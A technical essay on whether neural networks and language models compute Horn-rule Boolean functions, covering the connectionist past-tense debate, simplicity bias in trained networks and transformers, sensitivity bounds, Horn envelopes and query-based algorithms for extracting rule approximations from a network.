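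Rumelhart and McClelland argued that no stored rule is necessary. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. A rule can describe the shape, but the wax contains no statement of the rule. Their network had input units for sound features of the verb stem and output units for sound features of the past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the weights started at zero. When an output unit was wrongly off, training slightly raised its weights from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. When the unit was wrongly on, training lowered those weights. The network went through stages resembling those of children, including errors such as "wented".

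They wrote that rules still describe people's behaviour fairly closely. Their earlier word-recognition network boosted the letters in SLNT, which breaks English spelling patterns, as much as those in SLET, which follows them. Human readers also showed no difference between the two, so spelling rules were only approximately right for both the network and the readers.

The past-tense network, the best-known network without explicit rules, counts against inferring that a function isn't Horn because the network computing it contains no rules. Its output units were probabilistic, so the same verb could give different results on different occasions. Without this randomness, each output unit is an ordinary threshold unit, and a Horn formula can express its function exactly after suitable flips of its inputs, though the formula might be very long.

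Pinker and Prince (1988) replied in *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the network for making precise predictions, which they considered almost unheard of in research on how children learn language, but listed eight failings. Among other things, the network couldn't represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, and did not master the English past tense. They concluded that the facts of language are good evidence for rules in the mind.

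Pinker and Prince also made a point that doesn't depend on these failings. It is hard to point to a rule among the units and weights of a network, but the same is true of the circuit diagram of a computer that is proving theorems. The computer still runs a program that describes its behaviour exactly, at a different level from the circuits. Networks might likewise be the hardware on which rules run, or they might replace rules, leaving them as rough summaries. Pinker and Prince took Rumelhart and McClelland to hold the second view. They also allowed for a middle position, in which networks process symbols, but very different ones from those that linguists had proposed.

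I think both sides were partly right. A system may behave lawfully without containing rules, and it may contain rules even if we can't see them among its weights.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, developed the view that rules are only approximations. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules consciously, as a novice in physics does, but rejected the idea that intuition and fluent speech come from following similar rules unconsciously. In his account, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, any of which can be outweighed by others. Under ideal conditions the network may appear to follow hard rules, but its actual behaviour will typically deviate from them. A description in terms of everyday concepts will therefore be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and a complete and exact description is generally workable only at the level of individual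 units.

This is probably the closest the older literature comes to the claim by Blum and colleagues, whose variables, such as "nurse" and "Europe", are everyday concepts. But Smolensky presented it as a hypothesis, and he expected a substantial empirical assessment to be at least a decade away. Every function from a fixed list of true/false inputs to a true/false output has an exact description, so for these functions the hypothesis can only mean that the exact description is too long to be useful.

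Much of Pinker and Prince's criticism applied to one early design. The 1986 network treated a word as an unordered set of three-sound chunks, so it could not distinguish *algal* ("straight") from *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand, because both words contain the same five chunks. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) recount this example in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. They trained a newer kind of network that reads and writes words one sound at a time, and report that such networks learn the correct generalisations about the past tense and often make human-like errors, which answers most of the objections about performance.

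Kirov and Cotterell deliberately avoided the question of whether networks use rules. They were willing to call any system "rule-governed" if it picks up systematic, predictable patterns, and they said that even looking up an irregular form is a rule for one context. By that standard, almost every successful network is rule-governed. They also acknowledged that their networks' internal computations remained opaque. Seidenberg and Plaut, looking back after 25 years, found it unclear who had won the debate, though they thought that many areas of language research had absorbed the ideas behind the 1986 network.

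Testing whether a network computes by rules requires a stricter definition of a rule. Marcus describes the rules at issue as relations between variables, such as "add -ing to the stem of any verb". McClelland and Patterson add that such a rule is supposed to apply uniformly, regardless of the verb's meaning, sound or frequency. These are not Horn rules in the sense used here, because Marcus's variable can stand for any verb, including one that nobody has used before, while a Boolean variable stands for one fixed fact. If the variables were "the stem is walk", "the past tense is walked" and so on, a Horn formula would need a separate rule for every verb and would have none for a new verb such as "rick".

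In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. They studied how English turns adjectives into nouns with -ity, as in "availability", or -ness, as in "selfishness". They fitted two simple programs to the adjective-noun pairs in GPT-J's training text. One extracts rules from the pairs and applies the most accurate rule that fits a new word. The other stores all the pairs and picks the ending whose examples are most similar overall to the new word. The researchers compared both programs' choices with GPT-J's on 50 invented words for each of four adjective endings.

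For adjectives in -able and -ish, which each nearly always take the same noun suffix in English, the two programs gave identical answers and so matched GPT-J equally well. GPT-J chose -ness for the invented adjectives in -ish in all but 2 of 600 trials ("turgeishity" and "prienishity"). The short Horn rule "ends in -ish → takes -ness" therefore describes GPT-J's behaviour almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that GPT-J applies the rule internally.

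English is less consistent with adjectives in -ous and -ive, and the programs' predictions differed there. For -ous, the program that works by similarity matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices, compared with 65.7% for the better version of the rule program. For -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Their evidence from word frequency is stronger. If GPT-J simply added -ness to every adjective in -ish, how often a noun occurred in the training text shouldn't matter. But GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly if it had occurred over 100 times than if it had occurred at most 10 times. This held for all ten adjective endings that Hofmann and colleagues examined and for all 12 prompts. They conclude that GPT-J doesn't handle any of these endings by rule, which is too strong, because a network that applied a rule and also remembered common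 words would show the same effect. The results are evidence against the idea that GPT-J relies on a rule alone for regular words and stores only the exceptions.

### Rarity and training

The argument in Blum and colleagues' introduction starts from the premise that a neural network can represent any Boolean function, which is true if the network can be as large as necessary. The network needs at most one hidden threshold unit for each input z that the function accepts. The unit has a weight of 1 for each variable that is true in z, a weight of −1 for every other variable, and a threshold equal to the number of variables true in z, so it outputs true only on z. An output unit then outputs true whenever at least one hidden unit does, and false otherwise.

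A network of fixed size may be able to represent only a small fraction of Boolean functions. With a thousand 32-bit weights, it has at most 2^32,000 possible settings, while there are 2^67,108,864 Boolean functions of 26 variables. Such limits can change the proportion of representable functions that are Horn. A single threshold unit can represent 104 of the 256 Boolean functions of three variables, and 78 of those 104 (75%) are Horn, compared with 48% of all 256.

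Training matters even more. Let p(f) be the probability that training produces the function f. The probability that the trained network is Horn is then the sum of p(f) over all Horn functions f. If all functions were equally likely, this sum would equal the share of functions that are Horn, which is about one in 121 million for six variables. But training is meant to make some functions much more likely than others.

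For example, suppose we train a threshold unit on all 64 inputs of six variables and label each by whether at most one variable is true. The procedure that Rumelhart and McClelland used, without the randomness, is guaranteed to find weights that classify every input correctly if such weights exist, as they do here. The unit therefore always learns a Horn function, however rare Horn functions are. If we instead label the inputs by whether at least four variables are true, it always learns a function that isn't Horn. In practice, the training examples cover only some of the inputs, so the result also depends on how training generalizes to the rest, including any bias toward simple functions.

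The encoding can determine whether the function is Horn, regardless of training. In the experiment by Blum and colleagues, the function accepts an input if the language model's pronoun matches the person's gender. If the function treats a missing gender as a mismatch, it is non-Horn for any language model that writes "He" for some people and "She" for others, because an accepted man and an accepted woman intersect in a person with no gender, whom the function rejects. If a missing gender counts as a match, the function can be Horn. For example, if a language model writes "She" for nurses and "He" for everyone else, the rules (nurse ∧ male) → ⊥ and female → nurse describe the function exactly.

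The tasks that people give networks are a better reason to expect that many trained networks aren't Horn. A network that assesses loan applications might accept one applicant with a high income and another with large savings, but reject an otherwise identical third applicant who has neither. The third applicant is the intersection of the first two, so the function isn't Horn. The same happens whenever two separate signs are each enough for a "yes" and the network outputs "no" without them, which must be common in classification. However, this reasoning assumes that each variable is true when it counts in the applicant's favour. With the variables "low income" and "low savings", the same policy becomes (low income ∧ low savings) → ⊥, which is a Horn rule.

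## Which Boolean functions training tends to produce

Experiments on small networks show that training produces some Boolean functions far more often than others. It favours simple functions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. If training picked functions evenly, a trained network would almost never be Horn, since OEIS counts about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ Horn functions among the 3.4 × 10³⁸ Boolean functions of seven variables, or roughly one in 10¹⁹. Because training is so uneven, this rarity is weak evidence that trained networks aren't Horn. Simplicity bias doesn't show that they are Horn, though, because many simple functions aren't.

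### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave random weights to a network with seven true/false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. They then recorded its truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs. The table has only 128 entries, so a computer can record it in full for millions of networks. They repeated this up to ten billion times, and some functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

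The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. The function ranked r has a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. From this, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since ten billion samples can contain only a tiny fraction of the functions.

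To measure simplicity, they wrote each truth table as a string of 128 zeros and ones and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure comes from file compression. It cuts a string into chunks and counts how many different ones it needs, so repetitive strings get low values. All the common functions had low complexity. The results fit a theoretical limit on the probability P(f) of a function f with complexity K(f):

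P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function, so each extra unit of complexity divides the highest possible probability by the same factor. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends slightly on the order of the inputs, but frequency also correlated with measures that don't depend on order, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function.

Under Zipf's law, the rarity of Horn functions is very weak evidence of how often random networks are Horn. The 2.8 × 10¹⁹ Horn functions would have about half of the total probability if they were the most common functions, and almost none if they were the least common.

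### From random weights to training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied how simplicity bias affects the outcome of training. They chose a target function of seven Boolean variables, trained ten-layer networks until they classified 64 of the 128 possible inputs correctly, and checked their answers on the other 64. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points.

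About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with any given 64 examples. A learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other inputs. The trained networks did much better than chance on simple targets, but poorly on very complex ones.

To test whether simplicity bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a range eight times as wide. The networks then generalized much worse on simple targets, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This happened because complex functions far outnumber simple ones, with each extra unit of complexity roughly doubling the number of functions. With the normal range of weights, each extra unit also halves the probability of each function, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.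 With the wider range, the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, so most random networks compute complex ones. Simplicity bias therefore makes individual simple functions much more likely than individual complex ones, but complex functions as a group remain common until the training examples exclude them.

Mingard and colleagues also found that training behaves approximately like drawing random weights over and over and keeping the first network that fits the examples. The probability that training ends with a function f that fits the examples is then roughly

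P(f) / (the sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit the examples)

and it is zero for every function that doesn't fit.

The training examples alone can prevent a network from learning a Horn function. For example, the majority function of seven variables accepts an input when at least four variables are true. It accepts 64 inputs, which form 2,016 pairs, and it rejects the intersection of 1,470 of these pairs. A random set of 64 training examples will contain about 180 of these 1,470 pairs together with their intersections. Any one of them rules out every Horn function, so a network that fits such a training set can't be Horn, whatever functions training tends to favor.

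If the target is instead "at most three of the seven are true", which is Horn, the examples can never exclude all Horn functions. The network may still misclassify inputs it hasn't seen, but its function can remain Horn. Of the 128 possible single mistakes, only the 29 in which the network rejects an input with at most two true variables make the function non-Horn.

These were small networks on artificial tasks. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns on two standard image datasets, where weakening the bias also made the networks generalize worse. Those systems were too big for them to calculate the probabilities of individual functions.

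### Sensitivity and transformers

Truth tables quickly become too long to list as the number of variables grows, so researchers studying larger networks often measure sensitivity instead. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of variables that would change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs, and can be estimated from a sample. It is n for the parity of n variables, because flipping any variable changes the output. It is 1 for a function that copies one variable, and about n/2 for a function picked at random.

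*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its inputs one at a time. With random weights, transformers computed functions of much lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. The researchers also trained both kinds on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both began with functions of low sensitivity, and the sensitivity rose during training, but the transformers had lower sensitivity than the LSTMs when they fitted all the examples.

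The bias depends on the network's design. Among ten million random LSTMs with five inputs, about one in 30,000 computed parity, compared with one in 4.3 billion if all functions were equally likely. None of ten million random transformers did. Parity is far from Horn, so two designs can differ greatly in how often they produce a particular non-Horn function.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on inputs of 30 bits in which the first bit selected the task. If it was 1, the label was the parity of all the bits, and if it was 0, the label was the parity of four particular bits. On new inputs, the LSTMs were almost perfect at the first task and at chance on the second, while the transformers showed the opposite pattern. Transformers also learned other functions that depend on a few of many inputs, such as the majority of five, even when some of the training labels were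 wrong. But they failed on some functions that depend on five of 100 inputs. After training on two collections of film reviews, their sensitivity was no lower than that of LSTMs.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation for why transformers rarely learn very sensitive functions, whose output often changes when a single input changes. A transformer combines its inputs by weighted averaging, so changing one of n inputs typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. To react to every such change, the network has to amplify tiny differences. It can do this through layer normalization, which rescales signals to a standard size, but then a small change to the weights changes the amplification and therefore many of the outputs. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long inputs, if a setting of the weights computes a very sensitive function, most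 nearby settings compute a much less sensitive one. Training is therefore unlikely to find the weights that compute very sensitive functions.

The proof concerns the limit of very long inputs and doesn't follow the training process, so the paper also reports an experiment with ten-bit inputs. Transformers were trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, with labels from random functions, and then tested on all 1,024. The functions they learned had lower average sensitivity than the random functions, especially when there were few training examples. The limitation largely disappears if the transformer writes down the parity so far after each bit, because each step then depends on only two bits.

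According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), this bias makes transformers less able to learn some Boolean functions when the inputs contain errors.

### The lowest-degree solution

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) propose that when several Boolean functions fit the training data, networks tend towards the one whose polynomial has the lowest degree. Every Boolean function can be written as a polynomial if true is 1 and false is −1. Its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, so parity of n inputs has degree n. As Hahn and Rofin point out, Abbe and colleagues proved this tendency for simplified networks, but their evidence for transformers came from only three example functions.

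*Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes a task in which the target is the product ab and the training data leave out the input where both variables are false. On the other three inputs, ab equals a + b − 1, so a polynomial of degree 1 fits the data as well as one of degree 2.

A variation on this task shows how the same preference can lead to a Horn function or a non-Horn one, depending on which example is missing from the training data. The target is "exactly one of a and b is true", or −ab, which isn't Horn. If the training data leave out the input where both are false, the lowest-degree solution is 1 − a − b. It equals 3 on the missing input, which counts as an acceptance, so a network that follows this solution computes (a ∧ b) → ⊥, a Horn rule. If the data instead leave out the input where both are true, the lowest-degree solution is 1 + a + b, which gives ⊤ → (a ∨ b), a rule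 that isn't Horn.

Transformers don't always learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a test in which the target was "all 20 variables are true". Each training example had at most one false variable, always among the first 15. A polynomial of degree 1 that leaves out the last five variables fits these data perfectly. But the transformer correctly output false when one of the last five was false, and its accuracy on the test set was 100%.

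### From low sensitivity to short rules

Functions of low sensitivity have decision trees of limited depth, and a decision tree can be rewritten as a set of rules. A tree tests one variable at a time, and its depth is the largest number of tests on any path. Each path that ends in a rejection gives one rule, which fails on exactly the inputs that follow that path. A tree of depth D therefore gives at most 2^D rules, each with at most D variables.

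The theorem behind this link concerns the highest sensitivity at any input, rather than the average. It was an open problem for almost thirty years, until Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that a function's degree is at most the square of its highest sensitivity. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a function of degree d, choose a term that multiplies d variables, and fix all the other variables. What remains is a function of d variables whose degree is still d.
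2. Compare this function with parity on the same d variables. If the two agreed on exactly half of the inputs, the term with all d variables would be zero. So either the inputs where they agree or those where they disagree make up more than half of the total.
3. Picture the inputs as the corners of a d-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one variable. Huang proved that any set containing more than half of the corners has a corner with at least √d neighbours in the set.
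4. Parity changes along every edge. Between two neighbours in the set, the function must change as well, or it would agree with parity at one and disagree at the other. The function's sensitivity at that corner is therefore at least √d.

The third step can't be improved in general, because √d is the best possible value whenever d is a perfect square, according to *Majorana fermions and the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2019). An older result shows that decision-tree depth grows no faster than the cube of the degree. Combined with the third step, this limits depth to roughly the sixth power of the highest sensitivity.

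This bound is very loose. Suppose 25 variables form five groups of five, and a function accepts an input if every group contains at least one true variable. Its highest sensitivity is 5 and its decision tree has depth 25, but the bound is the sixth power of 5, or 15,625. No tree for 25 variables needs more than 25 tests, so the bound is not useful here. The function can also be written as only five rules, far fewer than its tree would suggest.

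The theorem is even harder to apply to trained networks because the experiments on transformers measured average sensitivity, and a function with a low average can still be very sensitive at a few inputs. For example, "all seven variables are true" has an average sensitivity of 0.11, but at the one input it accepts, changing any variable reverses the answer. Friedgut's theorem, which Bhattamishra and colleagues cite, gives a weaker guarantee that a function with low average sensitivity agrees on most inputs with one that depends on only a few variables. Such a function may therefore have a short approximate description, but the rules in it need not be Horn.

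### Simple functions that are not Horn

The usual measures of simplicity can't distinguish Horn functions from others. The table shows some functions of seven variables.

| Accepts an input when | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Decision-tree depth | Horn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is true | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| a or b is true | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| All seven are true | 0.11 | 7 | 7 | yes |
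| At least one is true | 0.11 | 7 | 7 | no |
| At most three are true | 2.19 | 4 | 7 | yes |
| At least four are true | 2.19 | 4 | 7 | no |
| An odd number are true | 7 | 7 | 7 | no |

"At most three" is Horn and "at least four" is not. The two functions are still equally complex, because swapping the zeros and ones in the output column of one truth table gives the other. They are also equally common among random networks if the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, because reversing the signs of the output neuron's weights and threshold reverses all its answers.

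Leaving aside a few functions, such as "a is true", whose opposites are also Horn, the same symmetry means that random networks compute Horn functions at most half of the time. This is because at most one of each remaining function and its opposite is Horn. The limit holds however strongly random networks are biased towards simple functions.

Flipping a function's inputs can change whether it is Horn without changing its sensitivity or decision-tree depth. For example, there are 128 ways to choose which inputs of the seven-input majority function to flip, and only the eight that leave at most one input unflipped produce a Horn function.

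The frequencies and complexities that Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues measured therefore do not show how often trained networks are Horn. Their method could be used to find out for small networks, since it already records complete truth tables. With seven input variables, this means recording 128 outputs and checking at most 8,128 pairs of accepted inputs. Trying all 128 choices of which variables to flip would take about a million checks per function, which is still little work for a computer.

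## The closest Horn description, and how to extract it by asking the network questions

Even when a function isn't Horn, some Horn rules hold for every input it accepts, and a single Horn formula combines them all. To find this formula, we take the inputs that the function accepts and keep adding their intersections until nothing new appears. The resulting set is closed under intersection, so it is the set of models of a Horn formula, which Blum and colleagues call the function's Horn envelope.

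The envelope is unique up to logical equivalence. If a Horn formula holds on every accepted input, its models contain those inputs and are closed under intersection, so they also contain every input we added. No such formula accepts fewer inputs than the envelope, so the envelope is the strongest Horn formula the function implies. We can still write it in several ways, for example as a → b and b → c, or with a → c added. Blum and colleagues therefore choose a particular form with as few rules as possible, counting rules that share an "if" part as one.

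An input that the function rejects but its envelope accepts is called a non-Horn negative example, and k is the number of such inputs. A function is Horn exactly when k is zero. To check whether a rejected input z is a non-Horn negative example, Kautz and colleagues intersect all the accepted inputs that contain z. The envelope accepts z if the result is z itself, and rejects z if the result is larger or if no accepted input contains z.

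### What the envelope loses

The envelope of the majority function "at least two of a, b and c are true" has no rules. The function accepts {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Intersecting pairs of these gives {a}, {b} and {c}, and intersecting those gives ∅, so the closure contains all eight inputs. The function rejects four of them, so k = 4. With 21 variables, the envelope of majority still has no rules, and k is 1,048,576, or half of all inputs. But replacing every variable with its negation makes the function Horn and reduces k to zero.

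Parity of three variables does better, with k = 1, since the envelope wrongly accepts only ∅. But parity does worse with more variables. The envelope of "an odd number of 21 variables are true" consists of 21 rules, each with 20 variables in its "if" part and the remaining one in its "then" part. Those rules exclude only the 21 inputs with exactly 20 true variables, so the other 1,048,555 inputs that parity rejects are all non-Horn negative examples.

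Deleting the non-Horn rules from a list doesn't always leave the envelope. For example, the rules ⊤ → (b ∨ c), b → d and c → d together imply ⊤ → d, because at least one of b and c is true and either one makes d true. The envelope therefore includes ⊤ → d, but the two rules left after deleting ⊤ → (b ∨ c) don't imply it.

Each of the envelope's rules is sound, meaning that every input the network accepts satisfies it, and any other sound Horn rule follows from the envelope. The envelope can therefore settle whether a network always obeys a given Horn rule. It is less useful for checking whether the network accepts a particular input, because the network rejects every input the envelope rejects but may also reject some that the envelope accepts. *Compiling relational data into disjunctive structure* reports this problem in Horn approximations of artificial and real data. The approximations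 had many superfluous models, so they could answer some questions about what follows from the data but were of little use for many questions about whether a particular case belongs to it.

Another Horn formula may make fewer errors than the envelope. For "at least two of three", the single rule ⊤ → a is wrong on only two inputs, {a} and {b, c}, while the envelope is wrong on four. But that rule isn't sound, because the function accepts {b, c}, where a is false. The envelope is the closest Horn description among those whose rules are all sound.

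### When the envelope is a good approximation

Blum and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Dechter and Pearl's *Structure identification in relational data*. Any Horn approximation will be very poor if the closure is much larger than the original set of accepted inputs, and can be reasonable only if the added inputs amount to a fraction of the accepted ones. The ratio of added to accepted inputs is 1 for majority of three and 1/4 for parity of three.

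A language model that writes "She" for nurses and "He" for everyone else would do well on this measure. Suppose its Boolean function uses the 26 variables from Blum and colleagues, rejects impossible combinations and treats a missing gender as a mismatch. The function then accepts 660 inputs, one for each combination of period, continent and occupation, including missing values. Its non-Horn negative examples are the 60 descriptions with neither an occupation nor a gender, such as "born in Europe after 1970". Each is the intersection of two accepted descriptions, one of a man with no listed occupation and one of a female nurse. The ratio is 60/660, or 1/11, so the envelope describes the function well even though the function isn't Horn.

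Kautz and colleagues objected that the envelope can be useful even when the closure is far larger than the original set. If a function of 40 variables accepts 40 inputs and its closure contains 2²⁰, the function and its envelope disagree on only about one in a million of all possible inputs. But a formula that rejects everything would disagree with the function on only 40 inputs, while the envelope disagrees on more than a million. Agreement over all inputs is therefore a weak test when a function accepts very few of them, and I think Dechter and Pearl's ratio is the better guide.

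The envelope can also be too long to write down, even if the function accepts few inputs. For example, Kautz and colleagues' function with 20 pairs of variables has at most 1,140 characteristic models. A function that accepts only those inputs has the same closure as the original, so its envelope is the same list of over a million rules.

Dechter and Pearl tried to avoid this by limiting the length of the rules to keep the number of possible rules manageable. Kautz and colleagues showed that such a limit can make the approximation much less accurate. Suppose a function accepts an input if at most four of its 40 variables are true. Rules with five variables each describe it exactly. With only four variables per rule, every possible rule fails on some accepted input, so the best approximation has no rules and accepts all 1.1 trillion inputs, while the function accepts 102,091.

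### Learning a Horn formula from questions

These calculations assume that we have all the accepted inputs, which is unrealistic for a large network. *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gives an algorithm that finds an unknown Horn formula, called the target, using membership and equivalence queries. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed formula matches the target. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, an input on which the two formulas differ. The counterexample is positive if the target accepts it and negative otherwise.

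A negative counterexample x must break some rule of the target. We don't know which rule, but its "if" part lies within x and its "then" part is either ⊥ or a variable missing from x. The simplest approach is to add every rule with all of x as its "if" part and one of these options as its "then" part. Later positive counterexamples will remove the wrong ones. However, the rules that survive may be much weaker than the rule we are looking for. Suppose the target is a → ⊥ and there are 20 other variables. If every counterexample contains a and a different set of ten other variables, each one leads to a separate long rule, and this can happen 184,756 times, once for each such set.

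The learner could instead use membership queries to shorten each negative counterexample, making its variables false one at a time and keeping each change only if the target still rejects the result. This can also fail. Angluin and colleagues use the target (b ∧ c) → d and b → a, with the counterexample {a, b, c}. This counterexample breaks (b ∧ c) → d, but shortening it in alphabetical order gives {b}, which breaks only b → a. The learner finds that rule and may then keep receiving {a, b, c} forever.

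Their solution is to shorten a stored negative example only by intersecting it with a new one:

1. Start with no rules and an empty list of negative examples.
2. Make an equivalence query with the current rules, and stop if they match the target.
3. If the counterexample is positive, delete every rule that it breaks and return to step 2.
4. If the counterexample x is negative, intersect it with each stored example s. Whenever s ∩ x is smaller than s, use a membership query to ask whether the target accepts s ∩ x. Replace the first s for which the answer is "no" with s ∩ x. If there is none, add x to the end of the list.
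5. Rebuild the rules from the list. For each stored example s, write one rule for each variable missing from s and one for ⊥, all with the variables of s as their "if" part. Return to step 2.

Intersection works because, if x breaks a rule of the target and s contains the rule's "if" part, then s ∩ x breaks the same rule with fewer irrelevant variables. It contains the "if" part because both s and x do, and it lacks the variable in the "then" part because x does. Step 4 changes only the first suitable example because changing several at once could leave them all breaking the same rule.

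The table follows Angluin and colleagues' example, in which the target is (a ∧ c) → d and (a ∧ b) → c. I wrote out the positive counterexamples that they leave implicit.

| Counterexample | Target | Stored examples | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | rejects | {a, b, c} | (a ∧ b ∧ c) → d, (a ∧ b ∧ c) → ⊥ |
| {a, b, c, d} | accepts | {a, b, c} | (a ∧ b ∧ c) → d |
| {a, b, d} | rejects | {a, b} | (a ∧ b) → c, (a ∧ b) → d, (a ∧ b) → ⊥ |
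| {a, b, c, d} | accepts | {a, b} | (a ∧ b) → c, (a ∧ b) → d |
| {a, c} | rejects | {a, b}, {a, c} | the three rules for {a, b} again, plus (a ∧ c) → b, (a ∧ c) → d, (a ∧ c) → ⊥ |
| {a, b, c, d} | accepts | {a, b}, {a, c} | (a ∧ b) → c, (a ∧ b) → d, (a ∧ c) → b, (a ∧ c) → d |
| {a, c, d} | accepts | {a, b}, {a, c} | (a ∧ b) → c, (a ∧ b) → d, (a ∧ c) → d |

In the third row, a membership query shows that the target rejects {a, b}, the intersection of {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, so {a, b} replaces {a, b, c}. In the fifth row, the intersection of {a, b} and {a, c} is {a}, which the target accepts, so the algorithm adds {a, c} to the list as a separate entry. The final rules are equivalent to the target, although (a ∧ b) → d is redundant.

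No two stored examples break the same rule of the target, so a target with m rules leads to at most m stored examples. With n variables, each stored example can shrink at most n times, so the algorithm must stop. Angluin and colleagues also describe a faster version, which first tries ⊥ as the "then" part and doesn't restore options that positive counterexamples have ruled out. For 26 variables and 20 rules, it needs at most 1,061 equivalence queries and 10,800 membership queries, although there are 67 million possible inputs. They point out that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every Horn formula exactly with only one of the two kinds of query.

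### The endless loop

The algorithm is guaranteed to stop only if the target is Horn. Blum and colleagues show what can happen with a non-Horn target, {a → ⊥, b ∨ c}, over the variables a, b, c and d. This function accepts an input if a is false and at least one of b and c is true. Its envelope is the single rule a → ⊥, and its non-Horn negative examples are ∅ and {d}, so k = 2.

The original algorithm starts with no rules and could receive these counterexamples:

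1. The target rejects {d}, so the algorithm stores it and adds d → a, d → b, d → c and d → ⊥.
2. The target accepts {b, d}, which breaks all of these rules except d → b.
3. The target accepts {c, d}, which breaks d → b, so no rules remain.

Now {d} is a counterexample again. Intersecting it with the stored copy of {d} doesn't make that copy smaller, so the algorithm adds {d} to the list a second time. It then rebuilds the same four rules, and the three counterexamples can repeat forever.

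The algorithm keeps cycling because {d} satisfies every Horn rule that the target obeys. Any Horn rule that excludes {d} also excludes an accepted input, so a positive counterexample will eventually remove that rule. Different counterexamples could avoid this particular cycle, but the algorithm still wouldn't stop. It stops only when its rules match the target, and no set of Horn rules can match this one.

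### The repaired algorithm

Blum and colleagues' version also stores the accepted inputs it has seen. For each stored negative example e, it intersects all the stored accepted inputs that contain e, which leads to one of three outcomes:

- If no stored accepted input contains e, the rule is that the variables of e together imply ⊥.
- If the intersection is larger than e, the variables of e imply all the others in the intersection.
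- If the intersection is e itself, then e is a non-Horn negative example, and no sound Horn rule can exclude it.

In the last case, the algorithm moves e to a separate list and excludes it with a rule that isn't Horn. The "if" part contains all the variables in e, and the "then" part joins all the other variables by "or". This rule fails only on e, so it is the weakest rule that excludes e. The algorithm keeps it only to stop e from coming back, and leaves it out of the final answer.

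Here is a run on the same target, beginning with the same three counterexamples:

| Counterexample | Target | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {d} | rejects | d → ⊥ |
| {b, d} | accepts | d → b |
| {c, d} | accepts | d → (a ∨ b ∨ c) |
| {a, b} | rejects | d → (a ∨ b ∨ c), (a ∧ b) → ⊥ |
| {a, c} | rejects | d → (a ∨ b ∨ c), a → ⊥ |

After the third counterexample, the algorithm can identify {d} as non-Horn because it is the intersection of the accepted inputs {b, d} and {c, d}. The rule d → (a ∨ b ∨ c) then excludes {d} permanently. The last two counterexamples lead to the target's real Horn rule in the usual way. The algorithm intersects {a, b} with {a, c}, asks about {a}, and replaces {a, b} with {a} when the target rejects it.

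The final rules still wrongly accept ∅, but the algorithm can stop because Blum and colleagues changed the equivalence query to check only whether the two envelopes match. The rule that excludes {d} doesn't affect the envelope, because the rules accept {b, d} and {c, d}, whose intersection is {d}. Both envelopes are a → ⊥, and the algorithm returns that rule.

An equivalence query that demands a full match would return ∅ as the next counterexample. Intersecting it with the stored {a} gives ∅, which the target rejects, so ∅ replaces {a} and the rule a → ⊥ disappears. After the positive counterexample {b}, the algorithm identifies ∅ as non-Horn and excludes it with ⊤ → (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d). It then learns a → ⊥ again from {a}, and the result agrees with the target on all 16 inputs. The weaker query can also make the algorithm lose a rule it has already found, because it may return non-Horn negative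 examples at any time before the envelopes match.

### How many queries it takes

Let |V| be the number of variables and |env| the number of rules in the envelope, counting rules with the same "if" part as one. Blum and colleagues prove that the repaired algorithm receives at most

(2|V| + 1)(|env| + k)

counterexamples, with one equivalence query for each and a last one that gets the answer "yes". The number of membership queries is at most

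(|V| + 1)(|env| + k)²

This second bound comes from their proof. The theorem simplifies it to a constant times |env|²·k²·|V|, which can't be right for a Horn target. There k is zero, so the bound would be zero, but the algorithm still has to ask membership queries.

For 26 variables and an envelope of 20 rules, the bounds are:

| k | Counterexamples | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,060 | 10,800 |
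| 100 | 6,360 | 388,800 |
| 1,000 | 54,060 | 28,090,800 |
| 10,000 | 531,060 | 2,710,810,800 |

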